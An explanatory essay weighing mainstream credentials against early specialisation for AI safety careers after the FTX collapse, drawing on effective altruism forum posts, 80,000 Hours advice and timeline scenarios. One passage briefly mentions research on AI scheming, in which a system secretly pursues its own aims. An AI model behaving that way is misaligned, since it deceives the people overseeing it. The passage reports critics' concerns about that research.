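# Building mainstream career capital as a hedge against shocks to the effective altruism movement

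## What the advice says and how the FTX collapse prompted it

Effective altruism (EA) is a young movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to help others and then act on them. *Notes on how a recession might impact giving and EA*, a post on the movement's main online forum, dates Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, to 2009, and the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours to 2011. Many people in EA consider advanced AI one of the most serious threats to humanity. The movement's donors fund much of the non-profit work on AI safety, the research and policy effort to keep such systems from doing great harm.

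Anyone who builds a career on that money depends on the donors staying rich and the movement keeping its good name. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ruining one of EA's largest donors. The collapse strengthened the case for building skills and credentials that employers outside the movement would value, so that a career in AI safety can survive if EA runs out of money or becomes embarrassing to have on a CV. This advice describes a hedge, a small sacrifice in good times that protects against a movement shock, meaning a sudden loss of funding or reputation that hits many of EA's workers at once. No single text sets out the advice in full. People have pieced it together from forum posts and career guides, some of which predate the collapse.

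### Career capital, and the ten-year test

The hedge is career capital, which is anything a person accumulates that lets them do more later in their career. The EA Forum's *Career capital* entry, last edited in March 2022, divides it into skills, connections, credentials and runway (how long someone can live on savings without a salary). 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* lists the same four parts under slightly different names, and its *Our new series on building skills* (February 2024) counts character as a fifth. These parts would not hold up equally well in a shock to the movement. Savings give a person time to look for work, and credentials that employers outside EA recognise help them get hired there. Connections inside EA lose much of their value when everyone a person knows is also looking for work.

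Career advisers also distinguish transferable capital, which many kinds of employer value, from specialist capital, which is valuable mainly within one field or community. 80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) gives the usual examples of management consulting for transferable capital and experience in an AI lab for specialist capital. The hedge, however, is meant to reduce dependence on one set of donors and one reputation, and narrow skills are only sometimes a sign of that dependence. An engineer at a commercial AI company has specialist experience, yet plenty of employers with no tie to EA would want that engineer. A person who has spent five years organising EA groups may have broad management skills and still struggle to explain the job to a recruiter.

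The clearest statement of the hedge comes from a reply in a forum thread, *Are we too cocky with EA funding or EA jobs*. The opening post described a movement "flush with cash, jobs, and new projects" that had mostly grown up after the 2008 recession and might not be ready for instability. The poster thought newer members and weaker performers were most likely to overestimate their security. A software engineer who wanted to move into AI safety replied that people making career plans should ask themselves, "What would happen if EA ceased to exist in ten years?" The thread appears to predate the FTX collapse, since neither the post nor the reply mentions FTX and the engineer called the movement's momentum "massive at the moment".

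The engineer also explained how to judge the answers. Someone passes if they would have been better off with traditional career capital but still expect to be fine, because it would be unreasonable to expect years in a niche movement to have no downside. The engineer advised anyone who would still need to earn a living but have no useful skills outside EA to change their plans. The engineer thought most people would pass, since private and public sector employers hire for software engineering, research and operations. In the engineer's view, the worry applied mainly to people very early in their careers.

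The engineer then applied the test to their own career. If EA disbanded, or if researchers solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims, and nobody needed alignment specialists any more, the engineer could return to ordinary software work. They would be worse off than after ten years at strong technology companies but would "hardly be destitute". Passing the test therefore requires an adequate fallback, not as many mainstream credentials (the degrees, job titles, publications and references that outside employers recognise) as possible, and a few years of ordinary experience may already be enough. The engineer thought a back-up plan would also make it easier to leave EA if the movement became overwhelming, which is hard for someone who depends on it for income.

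A follow-up in the same thread describes a failed attempt to return to ordinary work. Its author had been reasonably happy and effective in ordinary jobs before EA, and tried to go back after attempting several EA projects and finding they lacked the right aptitudes. But EA had raised their standard for what counted as useful work, and jobs they used to enjoy now fell below it. Each time they tried, they became depressed and anxious, performed worse, and quit, which weakened their CV further. The author knew of one other person in a similar position and wasn't sure whether the two of them were rare exceptions. Two cases are little evidence of how often this happens, but they point to a problem the ten-year test leaves out, which is that a person can have credentials that outside employers accept and no longer be able to bear the jobs on offer.

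### November 2022

Before the collapse, plentiful funding made worries of this kind seem less pressing. *The vultures are circling*, another forum post, described 16-year-olds its author knew who were receiving more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with six- or seven-figure grants, and warned that word had spread about easy money. *EA and the current funding situation* recommended "judicious ambition", which meant avoiding extravagance and being willing to shut down weak projects, but not failing by thinking too small.

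Much of the new money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. He was the movement's best-known example of earning to give, which means pursuing a highly paid career to donate the proceeds. His foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*.

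The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reports that its staff resigned on Thursday 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to, and that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had been funding them. The five signatories, who included the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of EA, apologised to the grantees and offered to help where they could as private individuals.

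For a grantee this could mean that a salary agreed in the summer would never arrive. Grantees who had already received their money could face a demand to return it, though they might already have spent it on rent and wages. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, those winding it up can sue to recover some of the payments it made before it failed, so that creditors get a share.

The damage could also reach people who had never taken money from FTX. In the discussion under the resignation letter, a commenter from Lightcone, an organisation that had accepted a Future Fund grant, said they had preferred Bankman-Fried's money partly because it left other EA funders with more to spend elsewhere. Once the Future Fund was gone, its grantees had every reason to turn to the remaining funders, which would leave less for everyone else. The most important of these funders was Open Philanthropy,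 a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Another commenter under the letter described it as by far the largest funder in the history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. A worker who loses a job in an ordinary industry can usually apply to the employer's competitors, but in EA those competitors often relied on the same few donors.

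The help on offer had the same weakness. On 21 November, *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* (High Impact Professionals, 2022) invited people who had lost Future Fund money to enter their background, interests and availability in a directory. Depending on how much the grantee agreed to share, the organisation would suggest suitable roles, pass the details to EA organisations that were hiring, or publish them on its website. One potential employer, the video maker Rational Animations, replied the same day that it was interested in hiring contractors such as scriptwriters and fact-checkers, and that its own funding would last until at least about March.

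The following April, a forum user asked how many people the service had placed. High Impact Professionals said it did not know because it had received no feedback from employers or candidates. The service therefore provides no evidence about how easily grantees found work inside or outside EA. Its design does show that the movement first looked for replacement jobs among EA employers, many of which were exposed to the same shock.

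### What advisers said afterwards

Within days of the collapse, some people who had been steering others towards EA careers began to doubt their own advice. On 14 November, Aharony (2022) wrote in *How should I keep mentoring in light of the FTX scandal?* that she had mentored or connected probably more than a hundred people and now felt she had done it "with hubris". She had assumed that people who deserved support would get it, and had passed on claims about priorities without examining them as closely as she would have liked.

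Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, replied 35 minutes later. He acknowledged that many advisers had told undergraduates and graduate students that EA had plenty of secure funding and that an EA career would be a great choice, especially as an alternative to the usual academic route. Both claims now seemed open to question, he wrote. But he did not recommend academia instead. He argued that professors accept many more graduate students than there will ever be professorships for, and he thought this much less moral than encouraging people towards EA. He also cited falling enrolment and a loss of public trust, and said he would not be surprised if many universities closed within a decade or two.

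Miller's warning counts against hedging by swapping a risky EA career for a supposedly safe academic one. It counts for less against getting a doctorate as a credential, because a graduate who never becomes a professor can still show the degree to a company or a government department, and Miller's remarks about the myth of a "royal road" concern only professorships. The other two answers were about how mentors should behave. Megan Nelson told Aharony to be honest about her lowered confidence and carry on, and Yonatan Cale recommended spelling out exactly where one might be wrong. Nobody in the thread told mentors to start recommending mainstream credentials. The short exchange is good evidence that advisers had oversold the security of EA funding, but poor evidence of what they told people next.

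80,000 Hours had more readers than any individual mentor and a closer connection to the scandal, because it had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn to give and then presented him as an example. In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), it said it would stop presenting him that way. On 30 November it added that it had removed its links to the Future Fund, which it had recommended as a place to work or apply for money.

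A fuller account followed in May 2023, when 80,000 Hours listed its changes in *How 80,000 Hours has changed some of our advice*. It stood by "the vast majority" of its advice. Most of the revisions dealt with character, moderation and the danger of doing harm by accident, but two bear on the question of how far to tie a career to EA:

- It slightly reduced its emphasis on getting involved with the EA community. The reason it gave was that the community's historical impact now looked "murkier", which is a doubt about how much good EA had done and not about whether EA could go on paying people. It still encouraged readers to join.
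- It moved founding a new project out of its priority career paths and into a list of high-impact but especially competitive ones. Here money did play a part. 80,000 Hours cited the changed funding landscape, along with the number of new projects already under way, which made a typical further one less valuable.

The same list includes a more general principle, that people should usually limit downsides before seeking upsides, "for both yourself and the world". A reader could easily derive the hedge from that, but 80,000 Hours did not draw that conclusion or mention mainstream credentials as protection.

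In September 2023, 80,000 Hours returned to career capital directly in its newsletter *Building career capital*. The newsletter said that 80,000 Hours did not usually recommend trying to have an impact right away, and that most people should spend their early careers getting good at something useful. The routes it suggested included a job at a leading AI lab and a master's degree in US policy, a mainstream credential that it recommended as one of the best preparations for a policy career in the United States. It did not discuss whether the degree would still be worth something if EA failed.

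The revised career guide of the same month comes closest to recommending the hedge but stops short of it. In the 2017 edition, 80,000 Hours had told readers to put transferable capital first. It dropped that emphasis from the new one, saying it could lead people to neglect experience useful for entering the most impactful jobs. The change predated the collapse, since the EA Forum entry on career capital had recorded it by March 2022. 80,000 Hours still preferred transferable skills, other things being equal, but for protection it told readers to have "concrete back-up plans" instead of relying on general transferability. That advice suits the engineer's ten-year test quite well, since a named job to go back to is a better fallback than a vaguely impressive CV. But the guide's summary does not mention a failure of EA as a risk to prepare for, and 80,000 Hours was now less keen on consulting,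 the standard mainstream credential, than it had been in 2017.

None of these texts, from the first statement in November 2022 to the guide and newsletter of September 2023, supports the claim that 80,000 Hours responded to the collapse by recommending mainstream credentials as a hedge. 80,000 Hours later gave a different reason for training outside the movement. In May 2026 its founder, Benjamin Todd, published *How to get good at something useful*, a new edition of the guide's chapter on career capital. It begins with Kate, who went straight from university to a non-profit, soon found she could not advance further, and returned to the corporate sector for several years, although her employer had not run out of money. She thinks she would have ended up ahead had she started in the corporate sector, and non-profit leaders often give the same advice. The chapter argues that outside training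 makes people better at the work, an argument that would hold even if EA's donors never failed again.

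## The case for building credentials outside the movement

In Kate's story, outside training is an investment. As a hedge, the same years are insurance, which is useful only when something goes wrong. One job can serve as both, and people who favour outside credentials often make both arguments together, but the arguments depend on different conditions. The investment argument holds only if other employers train their staff better than EA organisations do, however safe EA's money and reputation are. The insurance argument rests mostly on the risk to that money and reputation, and would hold even if EA organisations trained their staff as well as anyone else.

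Insurance and better training also call for different behaviour. People can often insure themselves without leaving an EA job, by saving money, keeping up old friendships and staying in touch with a former employer. Getting better training usually means working for whoever provides it.

### Outside training as an investment

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, gave the fullest statement of the investment argument in *The career and the community*. He published it on the EA Forum in March 2019, more than three years before FTX failed. He thought most people in EA should spend at least their first few working years building career capital instead of working at EA organisations. He made an exception for people who were clearly an excellent fit and could pick up skills very fast.

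Ngo believed that almost all the best mentorship for most skills was outside EA. An aspiring researcher would ideally do a doctorate under a professor who cares about supervision, and someone going into operations might join a start-up run by a successful serial entrepreneur. He also argued that once a person knows enough people in EA to reach most of the others through a mutual acquaintance, further contacts inside add little, whereas a contact outside is often someone nobody in the movement knows. People outside also tend to be older and more senior.

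EA organisations would benefit too, in his view. They find it hard to judge applicants, and work history is one of the better predictors of how someone will perform. Experienced recruits need less supervision and are less likely to do damage through unprofessional conduct or bad publicity. Ngo guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become worth more to an employer than they cost, though he called the guess "very uninformed".

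His example from AI policy was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. He was excited about it largely because its head, Jason Matheny, and his team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how American politics works. (An 80,000 Hours employee replied that Matheny's background was so valuable because it was already in the relevant field.)

Ngo also thought outside careers left more options open. Nobody can sensibly advise a student to stake everything on becoming a senior executive at the World Bank, but after two years on that track the student will know the odds much better. They can then continue, try another field, or apply for direct work with what they have learned. Ngo guessed that experience could plausibly make someone more than ten times as valuable in direct work "in many cases", though he said he was very uncertain.

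In making that guess, Ngo was comparing an experienced worker with the same person as a new graduate, but someone who spends those years inside an EA organisation also improves. Suppose outside experience makes a graduate ten times as valuable, and the same period inside would have made them eight times as valuable. The outside route then leaves them only a quarter more valuable, and they have to weigh that gain against any useful work they would have done in the meantime. Ngo gave no figure for how fast people improve inside EA, so his estimate doesn't show which route is better.

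He was open about how much he was taking for granted, and numbered five assumptions that he had not properly justified:

1. People often have influence because of their career capital as a whole, and not primarily because of their skills.
2. People can learn the most important skills in a range of jobs and carry them from one to another.
3. What people do in their first few years is generally much less valuable than what they can do later.
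4. EA should want its members to feel comfortable taking risks.
5. EA will be healthier in the long term if it draws a less sharp line between "committed" and "uncommitted" members.

For AI safety, the case depends heavily on the assumptions that skills transfer and that early work has little value. Ngo's example of transfer is that leading one team prepares a person to lead another, which is easier to accept for managers than for researchers in a narrow technical specialism. Early work does matter if AI timelines, the estimates of when AI will match people at most work, are so short that there may be no time for later work. The last two assumptions concern the community more than the individual. Ngo thought that if more of EA's keenest members worked in a wide range of fields, people whose projects failed would find it easier to feel they still belonged.

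Five years later, after the collapse, ElliotT (2024) made a more modest case in *Maybe let the non-EA world train you*. ElliotT still told graduates to apply for ambitious jobs at EA organisations, but wanted them to see an ordinary job as a good next step if they didn't get one. The post describes three ways that pursuing an EA job can go wrong. In one, a bright graduate spends months on applications and trial tasks and ends up with nothing. In another, the graduate gets a job at a young organisation with inexperienced managers, no proper personnel practices, and funding that can vanish.

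The third is what ElliotT calls "limping from grant to grant". In 2017, people who failed to get an EA job soon ran out of money and had to find other work. By 2024, a three-month grant and some contract work running online programmes could support someone indefinitely, especially if they were used to living like a student. The funder may be acting sensibly, because a small grant is a cheap bet that the recipient will turn out to be exceptional. But the recipient probably won't, and can spend years without a manager, a promotion or a stable income.

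ElliotT's career began with about two and a half years of part-time research and data work. That experience got ElliotT a probation period at Longview Philanthropy and a three-week trial at the charity evaluator GiveWell, but neither led to a job, which ElliotT attributes partly to not understanding what the employers wanted. The next job was a junior one at a non-profit loosely connected with animal advocacy, with an unengaged manager and, by ElliotT's account, little career capital to gain. Over three years there, ElliotT learned to plan, delegate, hire and run meetings, and then received offers from EA Australia and Farmed Animal Funders.

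This is one person's history, and nobody can know what three more years of trying inside EA would have produced. The benefit also came from training and hardly at all from prestige, since few recruiters would have been impressed by the employer's name. If ElliotT is right, a stable but unremarkable workplace provides enough training, and graduates who can't get into a top consulting firm can still build career capital.

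Several commenters on the post had reached similar conclusions. One had run EA groups in Berlin and then across Germany from 2019 to 2022, with no manager and little mentoring, and thought a year or two in consulting or at a well-managed technology company would have been a better start. Another, who recruits for AI safety roles, looks for experience of ordinary work and chose to interview one applicant because of two years in a warehouse, which the applicant had apologised for. These roles involved more work with outside organisations than research, so the preference may not extend to technical posts.

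The sharpest disagreement in the comments was about government. One person thought many more junior people should consider it, both for the career capital and because some senior legislative staff have surprising freedom to pursue the policies they care about. Another, who had worked with a Canadian cabinet minister and at Canada's National Research Council, replied that capable people in government "lose ambition" and learn to push paper. A third praised the British civil service, saying it puts effort into training and feedback because it cannot match private-sector pay at senior levels. Someone else pointed out that people with influential government jobs often have reasons to keep quiet about them, so complaints may be heard more often than successes. Most participants eventually agreed that the jobs vary enormously. A dull one would be a poor investment, but it could still be a decent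 hedge because other employers would recognise it.

### Outside ties as insurance

People who lose an ordinary job usually keep their friends, their references and their belief that the work was worth doing. In EA, all of these can depend on one community. The same donors may pay a worker's salary and the salaries of the colleagues who would vouch for them. Those colleagues may also be the worker's closest friends, and the worker's motivation may come from the movement's ideas.

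*From Passion to Depression and Pessimism* describes how its anonymous writer lost nearly everything at once. The writer had left a good job and moved to another city after receiving funding for EA work, and had spent years putting off relationships outside the movement. Then their main funder, which commenters took to be FTX, collapsed. The writer says nobody reached out. They became severely depressed, stopped believing in EA's approach and went back to their home country, where they were trying to start again as a freelancer.

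A reply to the post suggests that this can happen without a movement shock. The commenter had lost a job, could no longer afford to live in an expensive city, and never heard again from friendly colleagues or from people who used to request meetings at conferences. The commenter concluded that those people had been interested only in the prestigious institution. Others remembered a kinder response to the FTX collapse, including peer support and some money from Open Philanthropy for lost wages, decided case by case. That financial help depended on the movement still having a solvent donor.

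Credentials would have replaced only part of what the writer lost. The writer described their skills as "clearly valuable and rare" but was still strongly reluctant to return to ordinary employment, much like the person in the ten-year-test thread who could no longer bear ordinary jobs. Both accounts support keeping a way out of EA, but friends outside the movement and recent experience of a satisfying ordinary job may matter as much as a degree in making that possible.

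Other people do lack a strong CV. In *My mistakes on the path to impact*, Denise Melchin (2020) describes relying on EA while it was growing. As a mathematics student in Germany, she put her effort into EA volunteering and eventually stopped trying to get good grades because she expected to work at EA organisations anyway. In 2018 she applied for about seven roles, all at EA organisations, and reached the last stage four times. She came closest with a three-month trial at Open Philanthropy, which fell through because the organisation could not provide visas.

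Melchin was unemployed or underemployed for more than two years. She wrote that giving up on EA jobs was too horrifying to consider seriously because "I had left no line of retreat". In January 2020 she started as an entry-level data analyst in the British civil service. Her misery lifted almost overnight, and by November she had been promoted to a role with management duties. 80,000 Hours' written advice had been to keep one's options open, and Melchin blamed herself, not the organization, for listening to the version that circulated in the community. Outside credentials would have protected her against failing to get an EA job, which is a much more common misfortune than a movement shock such as a donor's failure.

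*If you're unhappy, consider leaving* recommends that people who keep failing to get EA jobs turn to their other social networks, through family if necessary, and apply for ordinary work. This advice is harder to follow for someone who has let those networks lapse.

Some of the protection is useful even if nothing goes wrong. In *Leaning into EA disillusionment*, a forum user called Helen who works on AI policy recommends outside friends and interests, partly as a fallback for people who want more distance from EA. She also thinks people will find it hard to judge EA's ideas independently if they sense that criticism could make them lose their entire support structure. Another forum post, *EA Culture and Causes*, argues that someone who has just received a grant to work on AI risk would find it inconvenient to stop believing in the risk. Outside options can also make people bolder. One founder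 who commented on ElliotT's post was "PRETTY certain" that they would never have started their organisation without savings and a job to fall back on.

### Credibility with outsiders

Outside credentials may also help AI safety as a field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), the reporter Celia Ford describes how researchers who feared catastrophe from AI set up their own training programmes, funders and forums outside universities. They had good reasons to do so, since academic labs cannot afford to train the most advanced models, and peer review is slow and often poor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told her that three months in this field is like three years elsewhere.

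Ford argues that AI safety's separation from academia has left the field with less scrutiny and less trust. Some academics who study language models complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, ignore mainstream venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Another group of researchers fears that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the errors of ape-language research in the 1970s. They note that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit set of authors who are already convinced that very advanced AI may be near. Ford adds that credentials and peer review also bring public confidence, which AI safety gave up when it left academia.

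Ford's report supports a career in mainstream research only indirectly, since she was not giving career advice. Someone with mainstream training is more likely to know the older methods and can submit safety work to reviewers with no stake in the movement. But a degree achieves little unless its holder keeps publishing where outsiders will read the work. Much of the benefit also goes to the field rather than to the person who spent years earning the degree, so people who think only about their own prospects will tend to undervalue it.

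Transformer is also an insider. Its primary funder, as Ford discloses, is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The outlet therefore has no obvious motive to exaggerate the field's faults, but even this criticism of the field's narrow circle depended on the circle's largest donor.

EA's reputation matters here as well as its money. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that the public now has great difficulty telling AI safety and EA apart, and quotes a former Biden official's remark that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts in the field, whose main complaints about the field's mistakes included "being too insular", according to Transformer. Ngo, one of the 17, said that an outside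 observer would find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives, since these tend to lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. A safety researcher who has also built a reputation in a university or a government department gives such an observer other evidence for judging those motives.

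## The case for going straight into specialised AI safety work

People who spend years earning a reputation in a university or government department usually have less time for direct work, meaning a job or grant aimed at AI safety itself. Those who favour specialising early think this is often a bad trade. They argue that experience of a particular problem is more useful for working on it than general credentials, and that AI may not leave time for long preparation. They also argue that safety work can impress outside employers anyway, and that some of those who leave to prepare will never return.

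### Capital built for the problem

The move away from transferable capital began with 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017). The review listed among the organisation's mistakes that its career guide had led some of its keenest readers towards consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups. 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely the best first steps for people who wanted to work on its top problems, and that most of those people should go directly into one of its priority paths, the careers it rated most valuable, or perhaps to graduate school.

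80,000 Hours briefly gave three reasons, without figures, for going straight into specialised work. Capital specific to a problem is usually more useful for working on it than flexible capital, so consulting is the best option only for people who are very unsure what to aim for. Many jobs with a high immediate impact also build good career capital. And in some priority paths, work by people who shared the field's aims was worth considerably more at the time than it would be later, so spending years on preparation would reduce their impact.

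The argument resumed in March 2019, when an 80,000 Hours employee replied to Ngo's *The career and the community*. The employee thought that people who can get a job at McKinsey can often get a more targeted job that is nearly as good a credential. Someone curious about policy would probably do better at a top think tank, which has almost as much general prestige and lets them find out whether policy suits them. The employee added that even Matheny could not have founded his think tank after a career in consulting or corporate law. The employee suggested asking which option would leave a person further along a priority path in five to ten years. Sometimes that is broad experience, but 80,000 Hours had found that it is more often narrow experience.

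Ngo agreed that a top think tank was a great first step, but objected that few such jobs exist and new graduates struggle to get them, so most face a harsher choice between general and narrow experience. The employee agreed that most of the highest-impact jobs are outside EA organisations, in government, academia, companies and other non-profits, so specialising early doesn't have to mean depending on EA's donors.

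They still disagreed about how well anyone can predict which specialism will matter. Ngo thought EA had fitted its career advice too closely to the jobs that seemed important at the time. He argued that if EA had been more modest five years earlier, it would have had more people in fields it had since come to value, such as politics. He had no strong opinion on whether the benefits of that modesty would have outweighed the drawbacks.

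80,000 Hours' record lends some support to Ngo's worry. People who had followed its earlier advice to go into consulting found within a few years that it no longer rated the choice highly. The correction also spread slowly, and in its 2018 review 80,000 Hours listed as a mistake that it still hadn't updated its writing on career capital. One forum critic asked how anyone could build narrow capital for needs five or ten years away when the advice changed so often. The critic imagined someone who prepares for operations jobs at EA organisations, finds the field overcrowded, and has to settle for operations work at an ordinary business or an ineffective charity. A defender of the advice answered that neighbouring jobs would still be useful, so a specialist in government AI policy could move to a think tank or another area of technology policy. Even the critic's operations worker passes the ten-year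 test, because ordinary businesses would still pay them.

By September 2020 Todd was unsure which kind of capital people should prefer. In *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (2020), an informal podcast by Koehler, Todd and colleagues, he compared two futures, 20 years on. His colleague Robert Wiblin warned in the introduction that these were not official positions. The specialist is better placed if today's priorities still hold, but someone with transferable skills can switch more easily if a new cause has emerged. The choice depends on how likely each future is, how big an advantage each kind of capital gives, and how much more pressing the new cause is.

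Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist does twice as much good as a generalist if today's priorities hold, and half as much if they change. If *p* is the chance that they hold, specialising is better when 2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or when *p* is above one third. Someone could then think the priorities will probably change and still be right to specialise. But if the specialist does only 20% more good when the priorities hold, *p* has to be above about 71%.

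Todd guessed that many of the best careers eventually need specialist capital. He advised people who are unsure, or who need both kinds, to build transferable capital first, because they can still switch afterwards. He was thinking of great civil servants and journalists more than consultants, and he also liked specialist careers with good back-up options. Neither of the two futures he considered involves a shock to the effective altruism movement. Such a shock would leave AI safety just as pressing, and a specialist's skills would still suit the problem, but it would be difficult to find an employer with funding from outside the movement.

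### Too little time to prepare

People with shorter AI timelines have a stronger case for starting safety work immediately, because they expect fewer years in which to use any training they do first. Three years of training is a small part of a 40-year career, but it is most of the time left to someone who expects only five more useful years.

80,000 Hours reorganised its work in 2025 because it thought companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most work, by 2030. Five years earlier, most of its staff would have predicted a much later date. It suggested that readers consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons" by choosing work that does good sooner, though it still did not think everyone should work on AI. One commenter objected that if AGI was only five years away, the world needed people with careers in nuclear risk and biosecurity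 to be doing their best work now. The commenter was defending other causes, but the remark also suggests that short timelines favour people who already have experience over those who are about to acquire it.

In May 2026 Todd described three scenarios on the 80,000 Hours podcast:

- The leading AI companies are right, and within a couple of years AI can do AI research. This speeds up further progress, and AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2030.
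- Bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, delay the automated AI researcher until the early 2030s.
- Present methods run out, adding computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

On another podcast that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd said the plateau seemed increasingly unlikely, though he thought a shortage of computing power could still cause one. He told Michaelson in a newsletter interview that there was at least a one-in-three chance of far more powerful AI within two to five years. That chance is high enough to plan for, but such AI could well take longer.

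Some people conclude that everyone should act as if the shortest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Todd pointed out that a student who has just started university may not have graduated by 2029, but after ten years of working their way up in government, they might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much. That extra influence could justify the risk of arriving too late. As the years pass, a person's ability to help rises, but each contribution becomes less valuable because AI risk is less neglected. Todd's compromise is to plan for a date slightly later than the shortest scenario. He thinks established professionals can concentrate on the short scenario because they have less to gain from further preparation, while younger people should generally focus on the medium one.

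This weakens the argument from timelines for people at the very start of their careers, the group that most worried the engineer behind the ten-year test. Todd recommends that everyone plan over at least five to ten years, and he thinks a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive can still make up for the time it takes within that period.

One forum writer argued in 2026 that the next one to four years would be critical and that a few unpredictable openings might account for most of a person's impact. On those assumptions, a six-year doctorate before doing anything useful "seems insane". The writer compared the situation to March 2020, when the people who mattered most in the response to Covid were not necessarily the most credentialed epidemiologists. But some of those people had spent years writing pandemic plans that suddenly became important, so the comparison supports being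 in the right place when a crisis comes, and long preparation is one way to get there.

People who want to move quickly can now find detailed instructions. With the May podcast, 80,000 Hours published a playbook for entering the field within months. It tells people to:

1. Take a crash course in the main problems and organisations.
2. Choose a type of work, such as operations, policy, communications or technical research.
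3. Ask people at the organisations they like what would make them a strong candidate in three months.
4. Apply widely.
5. Produce a real piece of work to show employers.

An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people hoping to work on AI risk thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch into the field in three months. The forum writer had seen many newcomers to policy become leading experts on a narrow topic within a year, because many topics are so new that nobody has much of a head start.

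These reports are based mostly on people who succeeded. The adviser noted that almost all the clients who found work in AI safety had followed the recommended steps, but this doesn't show how many people followed the steps and found nothing. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes the difficulties of attempting the move without a specialism. Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, had made the move a priority in late 2025 and was still in transition the following June.

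The fast-entry advice also allows for failure. Todd tells people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, including at a start-up or in government. The adviser suggests sending perhaps a quarter of applications to safer jobs outside AI safety that build particular skills. Both agree with ElliotT that people should try for direct work first. Trying first may mean some months of unsuccessful applications, but it can save people years of preparation they didn't need.

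### What outside employers make of specialised work

The choice matters less if safety work impresses employers who have no tie to EA. An early-career researcher asked about this on the EA Forum, citing the possible collapse of the whole movement as one reason to want some flexibility. The researcher imagined spending a few years as a "senior researcher" at a mid-sized EA organisation and then applying for a job in industry. A recruiter might accept the title, or might see a fringe organisation that hands out grand titles and count the time as three years of junior experience at best.

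One respondent, answering from an employer's perspective, would give little weight to titles that founders award themselves. They would rather interview a project manager from an unknown company than its founder and chief executive. Managing a team of four at a company of 25 would be "fine", as long as the company had lasted several years and was at least somewhat profitable. Many EA organisations could not meet the profitability condition because they live on grants. Another respondent suggested other signs of credibility, such as an organisation's age and size, a link to a university, or a large grant. However, a large grant from FTX would have added little credibility after November 2022.

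A third respondent left an IT start-up after eight months and spent six months working on AI safety at the EA Hotel in Blackpool. They worried about finding a job afterwards, so they kept their project for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, from becoming too mathematical and made sure it produced tidy, public code. Back home, they got an interview through a group chat. It was with a consultancy for web3 (blockchain-based) projects, and they did very well, partly by drawing on their work in Blackpool. The head of the consultancy even mentioned the respondent's experience with reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) on sales calls, though no customer took up the offer.

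This method works well for people whose work produces something outsiders can inspect, but it is harder to copy for those who organise EA events or write confidential policy advice. The respondent also admitted to an unusually "bohemian" tolerance for risk, and found work in an industry close to FTX's. The thread has no examples of people trying to leave after EA's reputation had suffered. One participant doubted that anyone could collect better data, since employers avoid explaining why they reject applicants.

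The MATS training programme pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for an initial 12 weeks. When advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS said it had trained 446 fellows in four years, and that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In another announcement, MATS applied both percentages only to alumni who had finished before 2025, which excludes more recent fellows, who had had less time to find work.

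The figures suggest that the field has room for many people who complete a well-connected programme, but they provide little evidence about the wider job market. They also combine jobs at commercial AI companies with jobs at non-profits that may depend on EA donors, so they don't show how many alumni a movement shock would threaten. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyses them, warns that participation was voluntary and that engaged, successful alumni dominate the sample.

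In an October 2024 analysis by MATS, three alumni who had completed the programme before winter 2023–24 reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of those two also did safety work. Some safety researchers can evidently get jobs that don't depend on EA's donors. But people who entered the field because they fear powerful AI may not want to fall back on building it.

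### People who do not come back

Someone who takes an outside job to prepare for AI safety may no longer want to return when the time comes, because of value drift, the gradual loss of a person's original altruistic aims. Adekoya, Tan and Michael B., in a critique of career-capital advice written for the Red Team Challenge programme, consider this danger significant and "underemphasized". They point out that it is hard to judge when to switch back and that switching always carries some risk, so people may do it too late or never. One commenter could imagine someone on a six-figure technology salary choosing to keep donating instead of "jumping through hoops" to change careers. Even Ngo warned in *The career and the community* that many people keep building career capital without ever using it for their true goals.

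Adekoya and colleagues refer to existing estimates of value drift but give no figure, so they identify the risk without establishing its size. Their remedy takes little effort. People in outside jobs can keep up a network in EA, go to its events and do side projects without depending on the movement for income. People can also drift without leaving the field. A researcher who joins an AI company to make its models safe, but ends up only making them more powerful, has lost sight of the original aim just as much as a consultant who never returns to safety work.

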